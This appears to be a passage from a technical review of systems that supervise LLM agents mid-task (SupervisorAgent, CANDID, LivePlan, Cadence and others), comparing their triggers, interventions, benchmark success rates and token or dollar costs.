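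Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, describe SupervisorAgent, which saves tokens mainly by changing what agents read. Simple rules decide when a supervising model should examine a step. On GAIA, it examined a step in these cases:

- A tool or program returned an error.
- The agent had made the same tool call five times in a row, or had taken another eight steps since the last routine check.
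- A result was longer than 3,000 characters, or a subagent had delivered its final report.

The supervisor can add a hint, replace the result with a corrected or shorter version, or ask another agent to verify a fact. It can also approve the step, but only for repetition and routine checks, where the agent may be repeating itself for a good reason.

On the 165 GAIA questions that Li and colleagues also used, a team of agents built on GPT-4.1 answered 50.9% correctly with or without the supervisor. With the supervisor, average token use per question fell 29.7%, from 528,000 to 371,000. The supervisor used 57,000 of these, or about 15%. Without counting them, the saving would have been 40.5%. The average time per question rose 37%, from 234 to 321 seconds.

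Lin and colleagues then switched off one function at a time. Without shortening, the token saving fell to 16.0% and almost all of the extra time disappeared. Accuracy fell to 47.9% without error correction and to 48.5% without hints. These drops are only five and four questions, so they are weak evidence that these functions helped.

One example shows how hard it is to tell whether a hint caused a success. The question was about a story on the website of the company that made the dog harnesses in a photograph. Without supervision, the agents paged through the website of the wrong company, RC Pets, and found nothing. With supervision, the agents had already identified the right company, Ruffwear, when one of them received a hint to search for the story by date, and the team then found the answer.

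Shortening text can also remove something important. In the cycling run, the table of yearly counts was long enough to trigger the supervisor, which would have kept the footnote only if it had identified it as relevant. Lin and colleagues found that even apparently useless text, such as page structure or a sign that a result had been cut off, can help an agent decide what to do next. The score on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, fell from 81.1 to 79.8 with supervision.

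### Replacing a repeated action

A hint works only if the agent can act on it. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) studied agents built on small models that operate a desktop computer through screenshots. After a written warning about a loop, the agent repeated exactly the same action in 61.5% of cases.

CANDID therefore changes the action itself. It first uses a simple rule to detect repetition, such as three clicks in nearly the same place within a few steps. The same model then confirms that the agent is stuck and generates four alternative actions. The harness discards those that would continue the loop and executes one of the rest. In one case, the agent kept pressing the paste shortcut with nothing copied, and one alternative was to type the web address. When the agent claims that the task is finished, CANDID generates four more responses and lets the agent stop only if they all agree.

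On 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, using Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 35.3% |
| Written guidance at every step | 33.3% |
| Written warning about loops | 37.0% |
| Written objection to a premature stop | 34.2% |
| CANDID | 38.8% |
| Generating and choosing among alternatives at every step | 23.5% |

CANDID raised the success rates of three models by 2.0 to 4.5 points. Choosing among alternatives at every step lowered success by 12 points (last row of the table), which supports Vasudev and colleagues' warning about frequent interruptions. A loop rule that reacted to two repetitions instead of three removed almost all of the gain for the 8-billion-parameter model, probably because some repetition is legitimate.

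### Specific advice from a stronger model

Larger gains come from systems in which a more capable model advises the agent. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, LivePlan. It uses rules to detect ten patterns in a coding run, such as editing before locating the bug, submitting without testing, or repeating the same steps. When a rule matches, a stronger model suggests the next step. For the more serious patterns, the harness also blocks the agent's proposed action.

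On the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the researchers separated the effect of the advice from the effect of its timing:

| Agent's model | No interventions | Same rules, fixed messages | Same advisor, every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

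Replacing the specific advice with fixed messages lowered performance by 4 to 9 points, and replacing the rules with regular checks lowered it by 2 to 5. The content of the advice mattered more than the rules for all three models, though only slightly more for MiniMax-M2.5. The fixed messages still helped a little, perhaps because they named the problem and suggested ways to proceed.

Regular advice can also be wrong. In one run, the agent had just opened the faulty code at step 10 when the advisor told it to keep looking for the bug. The agent explored for another five steps. By the time the advisor suggested a repair, the agent had decided to stop.

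In *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the advising model chooses how to intervene. If the agent is doing well or has made a minor mistake, it executes its next action and then receives advice. If it is stuck or about to make things worse, the harness discards the action and the agent tries again with the advice. The first check comes at step 5. The interval between checks grows by two steps each time advice is given without discarding an action, and returns to five steps after an action is discarded.

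With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and GPT-5.2 as the adviser, the success rate on 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks rose from 17.0% to 42.3%. A version of Wink that made the agent wait for its advice every five steps reached 34.0%, so advice in this style can raise task success, at least with a strong adviser. LivePlan reached 26.7%. Its rules rely on patterns in the agent's actions. No rule applied in 35 of the 152 runs that failed in an earlier test. In most of those runs, the agent had misunderstood the bug or only partly fixed it, without doing anything that looked unusual.

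Wang, Ye and colleagues also divided tasks by whether GPT-5-mini had solved them alone, so the threshold from Vasudev and colleagues can be applied to their results. Advice every three steps turned 37 of 155 failures into successes (*r* = 24%) and preserved at least 128 of the 145 successes (*d* ≤ 12%). The threshold is therefore at most 33%. The agent failed on 52% of the tasks on its own, so the advice should have helped. The net gain was at least 20 tasks. As with HotPotQA, a second attempt without advice would also have changed some of these outcomes.

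### What supervision costs

A supervisor uses tokens of its own, but it can also shorten runs or make more of them succeed. The cost per solved task combines these effects:

| System and agent | Unit of cost | Cost per task | Success rate | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupervisorAgent, GPT-4.1 | Tokens | −30% | 50.9% to 50.9% | −30% |
| CANDID, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Prompt tokens | +19% | 35.3% to 38.8% | +8% |
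| LivePlan, DeepSeek-V3 | Dollars | $0.05 to $0.15 | 21.8% to 34.1% | about +90% |
| LivePlan, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Dollars | $0.78 to $1.04 | 13.2% to 28.4% | −38% |
| LivePlan, MiniMax-M2.5 | Dollars | $0.24 to $0.24 | 52.5% to 58.0% | −9% |
| Cadence, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tokens | −27% | 17.0% to 42.3% | −71% |
| Cadence, GPT-5-mini | Tokens | +31% | 48.3% to 53.0% | +20% |

The savings are largest when the unsupervised agent is expensive and often fails. With a cheap agent such as DeepSeek-V3, the adviser can cost more than the agent. Token counts can also understate the total cost, because a token from the stronger model usually costs more.

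Supervision also makes tasks take longer, unless it runs in parallel with the agent, as Wink does. CANDID increased the average task time by 10%, from 359 to 396 seconds.

### Why the results differ

| System | Trigger | Action | Timing | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | A small model predicts failure | Undo the last action or give a general warning | From the first step | Task success | −34.5 to +2.8 points |
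| Wink | A model recognises a misbehaviour | Give specific advice | Every few steps, with a delay | Tool failures, tokens and engineers' interventions | 4% to 5% lower |
| SupervisorAgent | Errors, repetition, routine checks or long results | Give a hint, or correct or shorten the result | After a step | Task success and tokens | Same success on GAIA, 30% fewer tokens |
| CANDID | A loop or a claim to be finished | Choose another action | Before the action runs | Task success | +2.0 to +4.5 points |
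| LivePlan | Rules about the order and repetition of work | Give specific advice and sometimes block the action | Before the action runs | Task success | +5.0 to +15.2 points |
| Cadence | A strong model reviews progress | Give specific advice and sometimes discard the action | From step 5, at varying intervals | Task success | +4.7 to +25.3 points |

The information that comes with an intervention probably explains much of the contrast. Cadence discards actions much as a rollback does, but it also tells the agent what to do instead. An agent that learns only that it may be failing cannot tell a false alarm from a real one.

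The length of the run also matters. HotPotQA agents often had the correct answer in the first step or two, so an early alarm could only do harm. The coding agent in the main Cadence experiment averaged 53 steps without advice, and its first check came at step 5, when most of its work was still ahead. *PAUSE* (2026) intervenes once, at the agent's first edit of the source code, whether or not anything looks wrong. This timing fits Shen and colleagues' finding that the decisive step usually comes no later than the first edit, although the advice may sometimes come slightly late. *AgentTether* (2026) averages its signal over several steps so that one exploratory action doesn't trigger a needless correction.

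It is easier for correction to help when an agent fails often, but a high failure rate isn't always necessary. On SWE-bench Verified, LivePlan raised MiniMax-M2.5's success rate from 74.2% to 79.2%. The model failed 25.8% of tasks without LivePlan, so LivePlan must have rescued at least 19% of those failures, and more if it disrupted any successes. Vasudev and colleagues' threshold still applies, but the rates they measured don't carry over to a different kind of intervention.

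The remaining difference is the strength of the adviser. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues consider a stronger adviser a prerequisite, and Cadence gained only 4.7 points when the agent was the more capable GPT-5-mini, though GPT-5-mini's shorter runs also left less room for advice. Some of the large gains may therefore come from the stronger adviser solving part of the task. Neither paper's baselines include the adviser model working alone. An operator who can afford a stronger adviser should also test it as the agent, because it might solve more tasks alone than the weaker agent does with its advice.
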